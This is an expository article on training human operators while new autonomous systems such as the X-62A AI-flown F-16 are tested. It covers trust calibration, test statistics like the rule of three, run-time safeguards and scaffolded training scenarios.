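# Developing operator expertise quickly while new autonomous systems are verified and validated

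## What testing a new autonomous system asks of its operators

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in situations its designers did not script individually. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and armed forces are developing others, including aircraft that fly and fight without a pilot at the controls. Before such a system enters service, testers must find out where it works and where it fails. The operators who will direct it, supervise it or work alongside it take part in these tests. They must judge how far they can depend on the system, but almost none of them have any experience to draw on because it is new. Some researchers have therefore proposed training that builds this expertise quickly while testing is under way.

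The X-62A VISTA puts a crew in this position. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that AI agents, programs that had learned air combat in simulation, began flying in late 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that ran the project, reported that four teams supplied the algorithms and that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots sat in the cockpit, monitored its systems and switched between AI agents to test them. They never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base, where the dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place, also reported that the safety pilots never used the switch that disengages the AI.

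Throughout those flights, the pilots still had to decide whether to leave the agent in control. If the jet rolls hard toward the other aircraft, the agent may be using a manoeuvre it found in simulation that no human would try, or it may be making a mistake that the pilot has only seconds to correct. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the agents practised through "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation, so a strange manoeuvre isn't necessarily a mistake. The clean record also doesn't show how good the pilots' judgement was, because if an agent never does anything dangerous, there is no way to tell which pilots would have spotted the danger.

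### The terms

Verification checks that a system was built to its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives similar definitions and adds that validation should happen in the most realistic environment achievable. For example, a specification might require an aircraft to break away whenever another comes within 150 metres. Engineers can verify with instruments that it does so. Validation includes judging whether the rule is sensible for an aircraft meant to fly in close formation, and the pilots' view counts in that judgement. Much of this work happens in operational tests, which put the system under realistic conditions with typical users to decide whether it is fit for service. An operator who takes part in a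 test is called a "test player".

Trust, which is easily confused with trustworthiness, is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, the degree to which it merits reliance for a given task under given conditions. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for testers, makes the same distinction. It counts more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and over 60 proposed ways to measure trust in AI and autonomous systems. It also stresses that trustworthiness varies with the goal, the environment and the level of risk.

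Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, point out that testing is meant to remove risk, while trust means accepting some. Reliance is the behaviour that follows from trust, when the operator hands the task over to the system. Human factors researchers call too much reliance "misuse" and too little "disuse".

To rely on a machine sensibly, the operator needs a mental model, a picture of how the system behaves that lets her predict what it will do next. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) describes it as something a person can run in her head to try out an action before taking it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) place an accurate mental model at the first stage of trust in automation. Ososky and colleagues go further and argue that appropriate trust depends more on the person's mental model than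 on how reliable the robot is. For example, a robot that often gets stuck, but always in mud, is easier to use well than one that rarely gets stuck but does so for no apparent reason.

Automation bias is following a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* similarly describes it as a form of inappropriate reliance. An example is a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

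### The veteran and the new wingman

A fighter pilot with 2,000 hours who is about to fly with an autonomous wingman for the first time has extensive domain expertise, which is skill in the job itself, whatever equipment she uses. She can read an intercept, manage fuel and see a bad position coming. But she has no system expertise, which is knowledge of how the autonomous aircraft behaves and where it fails. She does not know whether it loses track of a target when two cross paths, or what it does when the radio link drops.

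Ososky and colleagues borrow a scheme from research on teams that lists four kinds of knowledge members of a good team hold: about the equipment, about the task, about who does what and how they communicate, and about one another's skills. They note that an autonomous robot is both equipment and team member. The veteran's knowledge of the task therefore carries over to the new wingman, but she lacks knowledge of the wingman as equipment and as a teammate.

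Experience can even mislead a pilot. People fill the gaps in a mental model with what they already know, usually about other people. In one experiment that Ososky and colleagues describe, participants guessed that a humanoid robot would know more about Chinese landmarks if it spoke Chinese, an inference that works for humans but has no basis for a machine. A pilot might likewise assume that an autonomous wingman that flies a difficult intercept very well will manage an easy one, because that is nearly always true of human pilots.

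### The argument for building expertise quickly

Lyons and colleagues start from this shortage. Their argument takes up one paragraph of the article, and runs as follows:

1. Experts estimate the trustworthiness of autonomous systems better than novices do, because experts can see more of how the systems work.
2. While a new system is going through verification and validation, its users typically have little expertise.
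3. The circumstances that call for autonomous systems are often very complex.
4. So anyone who wants an accurate estimate of trustworthiness at that stage should develop expertise as rapidly as possible.

The argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that experts judge better. Lyons and colleagues cite earlier work to support it and suggest that users should make more accurate estimates when they understand how a system functions and have learned to notice when it nears the limits of acceptable operation. Researchers could test this by training one group, leaving another untrained, and seeing whose estimates came closer to the system's actual record. Comparing existing experts with existing novices would provide weaker evidence, because the groups differ in more than knowledge. For example, the experts chose the job and stayed in it.

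Users of a new system lack expertise almost by definition, as long as "expertise" means expertise with that system. Lyons and colleagues support the claim by citing *Can You Trust Your Robot?* (Hancock, Billings and Schaefer, 2011), which is presented as a discussion of trust with guidelines for designers, not as a survey of what users know. The Department of Defense guidebook is better support, because it lists the lack of existing operators and past battles to learn from among the difficulties of human-machine teaming. How far domain expertise makes up for the lack of system expertise is still an empirical question.

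In a simple setting, operators would need no special training, because a novice could watch the system handle every kind of case in an afternoon. The case for special training therefore depends on the factual claim that people use autonomous systems in complex settings, which holds better for air combat than for a robot that moves shelves in a warehouse.

The article's argument starts with a claim about people who understand the *system* but ends with a call to develop expertise "in relevant, highly-complex domains", which the veteran pilot already has plenty of. The conclusion follows only if it refers to system expertise. This is the more charitable reading, since the training that Lyons and colleagues go on to propose (graded exercises, with support that fades as the learner improves) is largely about how the machine works.

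Lyons and colleagues also assume, without saying so, that training can produce system expertise within the span of a test programme, and that this expertise brings the same good judgement as expertise from years of use. This assumption is at least as uncertain as anything in the numbered list. The evidence is scattered across trials of accelerated training in other jobs, experiments with people who supervise automation or take advice from AI, and accident investigations.

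Testers can and should count successes and failures, but a success rate is an average. Operators also need to make estimates because they have to decide about each individual run.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration and resolution distinguish these tasks. Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of the system's reliability matches its actual reliability. Resolution is the person's ability to tell which cases the system will handle well.

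Take a system that succeeds in 90% of its runs. Four runs in five are easy, and it succeeds in 99% of those. The remaining fifth are hard, and there it manages only 54%. The figures fit together:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.792 + 0.108 = 0.90

Before each run, two operators estimate how likely the system is to succeed. Reyes says 90% every time, while Holt says 99% before an easy run and 54% before a hard one. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that runs given a 90% chance succeed 90% of the time, and likewise for 99% and 54%. But only Holt's estimates distinguish the runs that are more likely to fail, so only Holt knows when to intervene.

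Over 1,000 runs the system would fail 100 times if left alone: 8 times in the 800 easy runs and 92 times in the 200 hard ones. Suppose each operator steps in on 200 runs. Holt picks the hard ones. Reyes has nothing to choose by, so she picks at random, and on average the results look like this:

| | Reyes (always 90%) | Holt (99% or 54%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in, and the system would have failed (hit) | 20 | 92 |
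| Leaves it alone, and it fails (miss) | 80 | 8 |
| Steps in, and it would have succeeded (false alarm) | 180 | 108 |
| Leaves it alone, and it succeeds (correct rejection) | 720 | 792 |

The labels come from signal detection theory, a standard way to score decisions under uncertainty. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which deals with the remote operation of ships, uses them to assess operators and attributes misses and false alarms to poor calibration. That is not quite right under the definitions used here. Reyes is perfectly calibrated but still misses 80 out of 100 failures because she lacks resolution.

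Forecasters use the Brier score to measure both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. Reyes scores 0.09 and Holt scores 0.0576. The difference, 0.0324, equals 0.8 × (0.99 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.54 − 0.90)², the average squared distance of Holt's forecasts from the overall success rate. Since neither operator has any calibration error, the difference comes entirely from resolution.

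Whether Holt should take over every hard run depends on how well he would do himself. If he can complete 80% of the hard runs by hand, taking them over raises the overall success rate from 90% to 95.2%. If he can complete only 40%, the rate drops to 87.2%, and he should leave the machine in control even though he knows it will fail in nearly half of them. Ososky and colleagues similarly point out that robots do badly on some sub-tasks where people do even worse. A good decision about whether to intervene therefore draws on both kinds of expertise, knowledge of the machine and a fair idea of one's own skill.

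"Resolution" has more than one meaning in the literature, which can confuse readers. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) credits Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, with the first model to connect calibration, resolution and the capability of the automation. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), Lee and See used "resolution" for how strongly trust responds to changes in capability, and "specificity" for how finely trust varies with context. The case-by-case sense of resolution in the example is slightly different from theirs and overlaps with their specificity.

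Resolution is also easy to miss when researchers measure trust. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), effective trust depends on recognising when reliability is high or low and adapting to it, yet many studies still record trust as one overall user rating. Reyes and Holt could easily give the same rating. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes another common measure, how often users go along with the AI. That measure wouldn't distinguish the two operators either, because both leave the system alone in exactly 800 runs out of 1,000.

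### Three roles in one seat

The operator is part of the system being tested. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, expressly includes the human in the "system". Testers must evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret the machine's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well, and whether the user recognises unexpected behaviour and reacts to prevent a bad outcome. These evaluations test the operator's resolution as much as the machine. For now the manual leaves out systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error for reward), which probably excludes agents like those on the X-62A. Razin and Alexander also say that systems cannot be operationally tested without their operators. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024) reports on a 2021 workshop, run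 by a University of Maryland laboratory, where specialists in operational testing named neglect of the human element as the greatest challenge in developing AI and autonomous systems, though this is the opinion of only one group of specialists.

Operators also judge the system. The X-62A pilots switched between agents to evaluate them, and test players generally report on whether a system does what they need. Instruments cannot fully replace those reports. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that performs a task with 93% accuracy, but the task is not the one the operator thinks it is performing, or not the one the job requires. Only a person who knows the job can catch this, so judging the system depends heavily on domain expertise. Predicting where the system will fail next takes system expertise.

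The operator is also a safety backstop. In service, many autonomous systems will run with a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in only when necessary, or with no human at all. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that removing the operator removes an independent layer of safety, and that testing may have to begin before anyone fully understands the hazards. In a flight test, the safety pilot restores that layer. There is often little choice but to rely on a human during early testing, but Lyons and colleagues see this as a long-term problem, since certification that depends on a human to step in when the system fails gives up much of the benefit of autonomy.

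The effect of an operator's inexperience depends on her role in the test. If she is part of the system under test and performs badly, that is a valid result, showing that the system does not work with this crew and this training. If she is evaluating the system, her inexperience introduces error into the evidence. If she is there to step in when the system fails, her inexperience can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

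The roles also conflict. A safety pilot who steps in early protects the crew but prevents the failure that the judge needed to see, while waiting provides better evidence at greater risk. Building expertise as fast as possible creates a similar conflict, because operational tests call for typical users, and test players with special training are no longer typical. A programme that trains its test players far more than ordinary crews will have better judges and safer flights, but its results will be less useful for predicting how ordinary crews will perform, unless those crews receive the same training when the system enters service.

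## Why validation is difficult and operators begin as novices

By the time an autonomous system reaches a test programme, it usually works in most of its runs. The remaining failures are rare and varied, such as when low sun blinds a camera or a radio message arrives late. This makes validation slow, because a record without failures is weak evidence of reliability until it is very long. It also keeps operators inexperienced, because they rarely see the system fail and so have little chance to learn where it does.

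### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers with n clean runs don't know p, but they can work out how high it could be before such a record became a fluke. The usual cut-off for a fluke is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

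Medical researchers use the same formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies it to a side effect that none of n patients has had so far. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three".

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure (2,995, to be exact). The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would produce such a record at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the system is good enough. If one run fails, the same claim needs about 4,740 runs in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

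The X-62A's pilots never had to take over from the AI in 21 test flights. If those flights count as 21 independent trials, the formula gives an upper limit of 13% on the takeover rate, so the record is compatible with pilots having to take over on one flight in eight.

Very rare failures require an enormous amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile is a trial, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

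That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%, if the cars were about as safe as human drivers. Testers would have to record 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Cars twice as safe would have to drive twice as far, so the death rate gets harder to measure as the cars improve. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, and a few million miles without one would be enough.

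Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has roughly reached the first figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 50 million of those miles were new since the previous update, so the fleet must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. The company reports 95% fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but Clubic adds that it still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. The 275 million figure also doesn't apply directly to this fleet, because it assumes no deaths and uses a national average for all roads, while Waymo's figures cover city streets.

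Most of this evidence could only come from cars already in service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had raised the possibility that nobody could accurately gauge the safety of driverless cars until a great many were on the road. A test programme that must decide before a system enters service cannot wait for such evidence.

Testers rarely start with no knowledge of a system, however. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a reworking of Kalra and Paddock's problem in which the aim is to find how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. For example, suppose a design fails once in 10,000 runs, or once in 100 if the engineers have made a certain mistake. If their earlier work leaves a 10% chance of the mistake, 300 runs without a failure reduce it to 0.6%. If it leaves a 50% chance, the same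 runs reduce it to 4.8%. According to the post, this approach is more realistic, but strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on what the engineers could justify beforehand.

### What the formula leaves out

The rule of three works only if the test runs are a fair sample of the conditions the system will face in service. If a system fails in 0.1% of runs in dry weather and 5% in rain, and it rains in 2% of the tests, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If the same system then enters service somewhere with rain on 40% of days, the rate is about 2.1%, ten times as high. Waymo's record also varies with location. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was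 small.

Military testers often don't know how common different operating conditions will be, whereas road planners know roughly how often it rains and how many cyclists there are. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that random sampling won't work for complex autonomous systems because nobody knows the distribution to sample from, even when there is no enemy. An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the system fails and trying to bring them about.

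An autonomous system can also face far too many situations to test each one. The Department of Defense guidebook lists factors such as weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Even 30 yes-or-no factors give more than a billion combinations.

Testers can choose a small set of runs instead of trying every combination of conditions. With 30 yes-or-no factors, eight well-chosen runs are enough to include every combination of values for any two factors. This works when failures depend on one or two factors, such as rain at night, but it can easily miss a failure that needs rain, low sun and a damaged sensor at once. The Department of Defense recommends statistical test design for good coverage. Sparrow and colleagues say that such methods can't guarantee it, because these systems behave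 in ways that are too complex and a small change in input can have a large effect. Both can be right, because designed tests find more failures per run than haphazard ones but don't justify claims about untested combinations.

The assumption that test runs are independent also often fails. If testers fly 30 scenarios 100 times each and the software responds the same way each time, the 3,000 runs cover only 30 distinct cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%, not 0.1%. Similarly, Sparrow and colleagues point out that fleet machines that share a design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Human pilots make different mistakes from one another, so those in a squadron rarely all make the same mistake at the same time.

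Testers also cannot rely on testing each part separately, because some faults appear only when the parts operate together. The Department of Defense gives the example of an underwater vehicle whose acoustic communications interfere with its sonar. Each could pass every test when run alone. A navigation program might also assume that the vehicle can turn more sharply than it can.

To count failures, testers must also agree on what a failure is, and vague requirements make this difficult. The Department of Defense describes engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". A list of forbidden objects will always leave something out. If the engineers ask only for "safe" behaviour, testers have nothing to measure. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series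 of workshops, calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. It also makes validation harder, because two test players can watch the same run and disagree about whether it went well.

Learned components, which get their behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer, are also hard to validate because engineers have no good theory of how neural networks behave. They do have one for steel, so they can be confident that a bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a car that has learned to stop at a certain shade of red instead of at stop signs. It would pass any test in which stop signs were the only red things on the road, but it would also brake for a red van. Watching a machine from outside also reveals little about why it did the wrong thing. It may have misread its surroundings,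 drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading, or chosen badly among its options. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers need instruments inside the machine's decision process to tell these causes apart.

Finally, the software may change before the testers have finished. The Department of Defense notes that testing gets harder when updates arrive weekly or daily. If a team completes 50 runs a week and the system is updated every week, no version gets more than 50 runs, and 50 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The team can count earlier runs if it has good reason to think the update wouldn't have changed their results. But this is hard to establish for learned components, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

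### What fifty runs teach an operator

The same arithmetic applies to someone learning to use the system. If the system fails in 1% of runs, an operator who watches 50 runs has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of seeing no failures. Another 31% of operators would see one failure, and 9% would see two or more. None of them could observe the true rate, because 50 runs can only produce observed rates of 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. Three operators with identical training could therefore accurately observe their own runs and still reach different conclusions: that the system never fails, fails occasionally, or is rather unreliable.

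If a system fails in 1% of runs, an operator must watch 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By the same equation, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

An operator learns little from one failure about where failures happen, and resolution depends on that knowledge. Suppose the 1% of runs that fail are split equally among ten kinds of failure, each with its own warning signs. An operator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a particular kind, and about 5,300 for a 95% chance of seeing all ten at least once. At four runs a day, every day, 5,300 runs take more than three and a half years.

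These figures assume that operators learn only from failures they see in ordinary use. Operators can also read reports, talk to the engineers or practise in a simulator, and a good instructor might explain all ten kinds of failure in a morning. But these methods can only teach failures that someone has already found, and many failures in a new system are still unknown.

### The conditions for skilled intuition

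Experienced people often judge a situation well without being able to explain how. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experts such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure, expected to disagree about when such intuitions deserve trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and people must have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

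An environment can be regular even if individual outcomes are unpredictable. Poker involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable and good players learn them. Kahneman and Klein accept that firefighters and nurses can develop real intuitive skill, but doubt that stock pickers or long-range political forecasters can. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition without the experience to back it up.

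A new autonomous system partly meets the first condition. As long as its software stays the same, it probably behaves more regularly than the stock market, and it doesn't get tired. But the operator has to be able to see the regularity. The car that stops at a shade of red is consistent, but its behaviour would baffle passengers until someone worked out that the colour was the cause. Other systems are so sensitive that tiny differences in input change what they do.

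*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI adviser that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Small changes in its data make the recommended order change erratically, and the controllers can't make sense of it in the time they have. They might start to ignore the adviser, or follow it without understanding its recommendations. Neither response requires them to tell good advice from bad, and they are unlikely to learn how because they cannot find a pattern in the recommendations.

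A new system does much worse on feedback. Operators get plenty of it about successes but very little about failures, for the reasons in the last section. Taking over removes some of the feedback about failures, because a safety pilot who does so never finds out whether she needed to. If she assumes she was right, each takeover makes her more confident but no more accurate. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between.

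Test teams can provide some of the feedback and experience of failures that operators lack in normal service. Kalra and Paddock note that developers of self-driving cars can analyse a takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Drivers can learn from each takeover if they are told the result. Test teams can also make failures more common in training than in service, which is the idea behind proposals to train operators on deliberately difficult scenarios.

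Kahneman and Klein reviewed research on human experts, not autonomous systems, so applying their conditions to people who supervise these systems is an inference. It seems reasonable, since an operator who senses that a machine is about to go wrong is doing much the same thing as a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse. But the operator of a new system lacks the nurse's experience of many earlier cases.

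### The missing community of operators

In most jobs, newcomers learn from their colleagues as well as from their own experience. For example, one operator who watches 50 runs of a system with a 1% failure rate will probably see no failures. If 20 operators watch 50 runs each and share what they saw, they can expect about ten failures in their combined 1,000 runs. The chance that none of them sees a failure is less than 1 in 20,000.

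New autonomous systems have no experienced group behind them. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists thirteen challenges in testing them: requirements, infrastructure, personnel, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, ethics, data, human-autonomy teaming, black-box components, missions that change over time, systems that learn in use, test coverage, and integration with other equipment. Two of these, personnel and teaming, directly concern the shortage of experience.

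The Department of Defense describes a workforce in which different people hold the knowledge of testing and the knowledge of autonomy. Its testers know how to run tests but have no training or experience in the new technology. Specialists in autonomy, particularly those who work on software and AI, don't know military testing, and other people the tests depend on know neither. The Department warns that poor testing passes the risk on to end users, and that commanders and operators who misunderstand the technology may use it for the wrong things. Like the operators, the people who design the tests are often new to autonomy, so they may not be able to tell operators what to watch for.

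The part on teaming explains why the usual way of building up knowledge doesn't work for autonomous aircraft. Crews of conventional equipment plan missions together, fly them, compare notes and pass on what they learned. An autonomous aircraft can't contribute to this process because it has no pilot to describe what she saw or why she turned left, and the Department of Defense says that such systems cannot yet explain detailed concepts to other operators. The lack of veteran operators and earlier battles to learn from also makes it hard to work out how people and machines should divide the job.

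Sparrow and colleagues write that engineers traditionally finished a system and then trained people to use it. They doubt that this will work for autonomous systems, because performance depends so much on when and how the person and the machine interact. They want real operators, or people very like them, to take part in experiments during development. These participants would be the first to gain expertise with the system, but on early versions that differ from the one that enters service.

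The Department of Defense expects the shortage of experienced operators to ease as today's operators build expertise with simpler machines. These first teams may eventually create a new kind of operator community. If so, the shortage is a problem of the first generation, and it is most severe during the first operational tests. Specialists in testing and autonomy helped draw up the guidebook's list of challenges, so the list is a good guide to what practitioners worry about. The guidebook includes no measurements of how much operators' inexperience distorts test results or how quickly that inexperience wears off.

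### When an update makes a correct mental model wrong

Operators can also lose expertise they already have. Holt, the operator in the earlier example, left the easy runs to the system (99% success) and did the hard ones by hand (80%, against the system's 54%). Now the developers release an update. The system succeeds in 95% of hard runs, but as a side effect it now succeeds in only 94% of easy ones. Nobody tells Holt, who carries on as before. Over 1,000 runs, 800 of them easy:

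| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the system alone | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Failures in easy runs if left alone (Holt misses these) | 8 | 48 |
| Failures in hard runs if left alone (Holt prevents or takes on these) | 92 | 10 |
| Success rate of the system and Holt together | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The update improved the machine but made the team perform worse. Holt would now do better to leave the machine alone. He still faithfully applies the mental model he learned, which was correct at the time but no longer describes the system. Reyes, who expected 90% success on every run regardless of conditions, is now off by only 4.2 percentage points. When a machine's weaknesses change, an operator who knew them in detail can be misled more than one who did not.

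Holt would probably notice before long, because he could expect three failures in his next 50 easy runs. But if an update introduced a rarer failure, one that happens once in 1,000 runs, there would be a 95% chance that he would not see it in the next 50.

Some systems may change without a developer update because they learn while in use. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but the vehicle could behave very differently the next time its route crosses bare earth. The Department says that such systems are not yet widespread, and that test results show only how they behaved when they were tested.

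Testers commonly rerun old tests after an update (regression testing), which can show that the new version still does what the old one did in those cases. The results help operators only if someone translates them into terms they can use, such as "it now handles crossing targets well, but take more care near low cloud". A programme could also freeze the software during an operational test. All the test runs would then count towards the same version and the operators' knowledge would stay valid, but the programme would have to leave known faults unfixed until the test ended, and what it learned would start to go out of date with the next release.

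### Simulation, proof and run-time safeguards

Because good judgement is so hard to acquire, it may be better to rely on it less. Engineers already approve systems that they could never test thoroughly. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of explosives, which the American military puts into service once analysis shows that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three million trials without a failure, so engineers combine tests with other evidence to argue that the explosives are safe. For autonomous systems, much of that other evidence would come from simulation, mathematical proof and automatic safeguards, and little of it would depend on an operator's opinion.

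Simulation makes it possible to run enough trials. A simulator can complete 3,000 overnight, deliberately include rare combinations of conditions, and simulate crashes without destroying real aircraft. But the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If the programmers didn't know that sea spray interferes with a sensor, no number of simulated runs will reveal the problem. The Department of Defense says that simulators often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare, and that adversaries actively hide their plans and capabilities. Real test runs are therefore still needed to check the simulator, and someone who knows the job has to identify what it leaves out.

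Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. In model checking, for example, engineers build a simplified model of the system, and a program checks every state the model can reach for rule violations. Testing cannot match this, however many runs are made, because it covers only a sample of cases. The Department of Defense warns that the method can require too much computing for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Topcu and colleagues add that unpredictably changing surroundings, learned components and handovers to human operators have limited its impact on autonomous systems. Even a perfect proof only verifies the design against its specification and cannot show that the specification is right.

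Run-time assurance pairs a system that may misbehave with a simpler, predictable program that monitors it during operation and takes control if the system approaches a limit, such as a minimum altitude. This works even if nobody understands the system's learned component, and the Department of Defense points out that it lets testers try more adventurous behaviour safely. For a danger with a clear boundary, a program that reacts in milliseconds is likely to be a better safeguard than a pilot, which is a good argument against asking operators to guard against everything.

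The limits that a safeguard enforces are hard to define. A minimum altitude is one number, but a safe distance from other aircraft depends on speed, angle, weather and what the other aircraft are doing. The Department of Defense describes defining such limits and checking them in real time as a significant challenge. Developers also need to know the range of conditions they designed the system for, and according to Larwood and colleagues, how to validate that range is an open research question. A safeguard also protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. For example, it would not trigger if an aircraft followed the wrong target while staying within every limit.

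Safeguards can also make it harder for operators to learn how a system fails. If a system fails in 1% of runs and a safeguard catches nine out of ten failures, one run in 1,000 still goes wrong. The system is much safer, but an operator who watches 50 runs now has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. Unless the team records each time the safeguard activates and shows the operator what happened, she will know less about the system's weaknesses than she would without the safeguard. When a failure does get past it, the cause will probably be something the designers did not foresee, and she will have had almost no practice handling failures.

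The Department of Defense does not expect any of these methods to fully validate a system before it enters service. It says that complete testing is often impossible by then, that many of the most serious failures are very rare, and that testing will probably have to continue after the system is accepted. Ordinary crews, with whatever training they have had, will therefore be the first to encounter some of the system's failures.

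## The proposal to train operators with scaffolded scenarios

Operators may meet failures that testing missed, so they need to recognise when a system is close to its limits. Lyons and colleagues propose teaching this skill during verification and validation. Designers first make the system transparent, so that people can see what it is trying to do and why. Operators then work through a series of exercises with it. They get a lot of help at first, and as they improve, the exercises get harder and the help is reduced.

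### What "verify" and "validate" mean in the method

Engineers usually verify a system against its specification and validate it against its users' needs. Lyons and colleagues apply both terms to trust. They "verify" trustworthiness through transparency, meaning communication of whatever helps the human and the machine share intent and awareness of the situation. They "validate" it by taking operators through varied scenarios and drawing on the operators' perceptions. They say the usual software requirements still apply, so their method supplements ordinary verification and validation.

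Transparency means different things for designers, testers and users. Designers should be able to trace the machine's behaviour to its code. Testers should be able to trace a change in sensor data to a change in the surroundings. Users should be able to anticipate what the machine will do next and understand why it makes errors. The first two tasks are fairly close to ordinary verification, but they are hard for learned components because nobody can trace behaviour learned from data to a line of code. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are among the hardest kinds of software to explain.

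The scenarios depart further from the usual meaning of validation. Lyons and colleagues write in one place of validating the operator's trust and in another of validating the system's trustworthiness, but the two need different evidence. A pilot might have well-founded trust in an autonomous wingman because she can predict accurately when it will fail, yet it may still fail too often to enter service. The scenarios are therefore better seen as preparation for validation. They can produce operators whose judgement is useful, but testers still have to count the system's successes and failures.

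### Five models of the machine

Lyons and colleagues divide what the trainee should learn about the system into five "models", which together make up her mental model. She learns the basics of each and then meets them in as many different scenarios as possible. (An earlier version of the framework has a sixth model, of the human's own state, which the training leaves out.)

The intentional model covers the machine's purpose, its goals and the moral rules its designers gave it. Trainees should learn it early so that they know roughly what to expect when they are unsure. The scenarios involve conflicting goals or an ethical dilemma, because the limits of the machine's intentions are clearest when it has difficulty keeping to them. For example, a wingman ordered to protect the lead aircraft and stay out of a certain zone may be unable to follow both orders if the threat is inside the zone. The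 instructor can remind the trainee of the original intentions, explain why the situation made them hard to carry out, or ask the trainee to work out the reason.

The environment model covers how the machine gathers and uses information about its surroundings. In these scenarios the information is incomplete, contradictory or wrong, as when two sensors disagree about a target's location. Trainees also practise with good and poor communications links. The instructor can point out something the trainee overlooked, explain a suspected conflict between signals, or advise her on how to recover after losing track of the situation.

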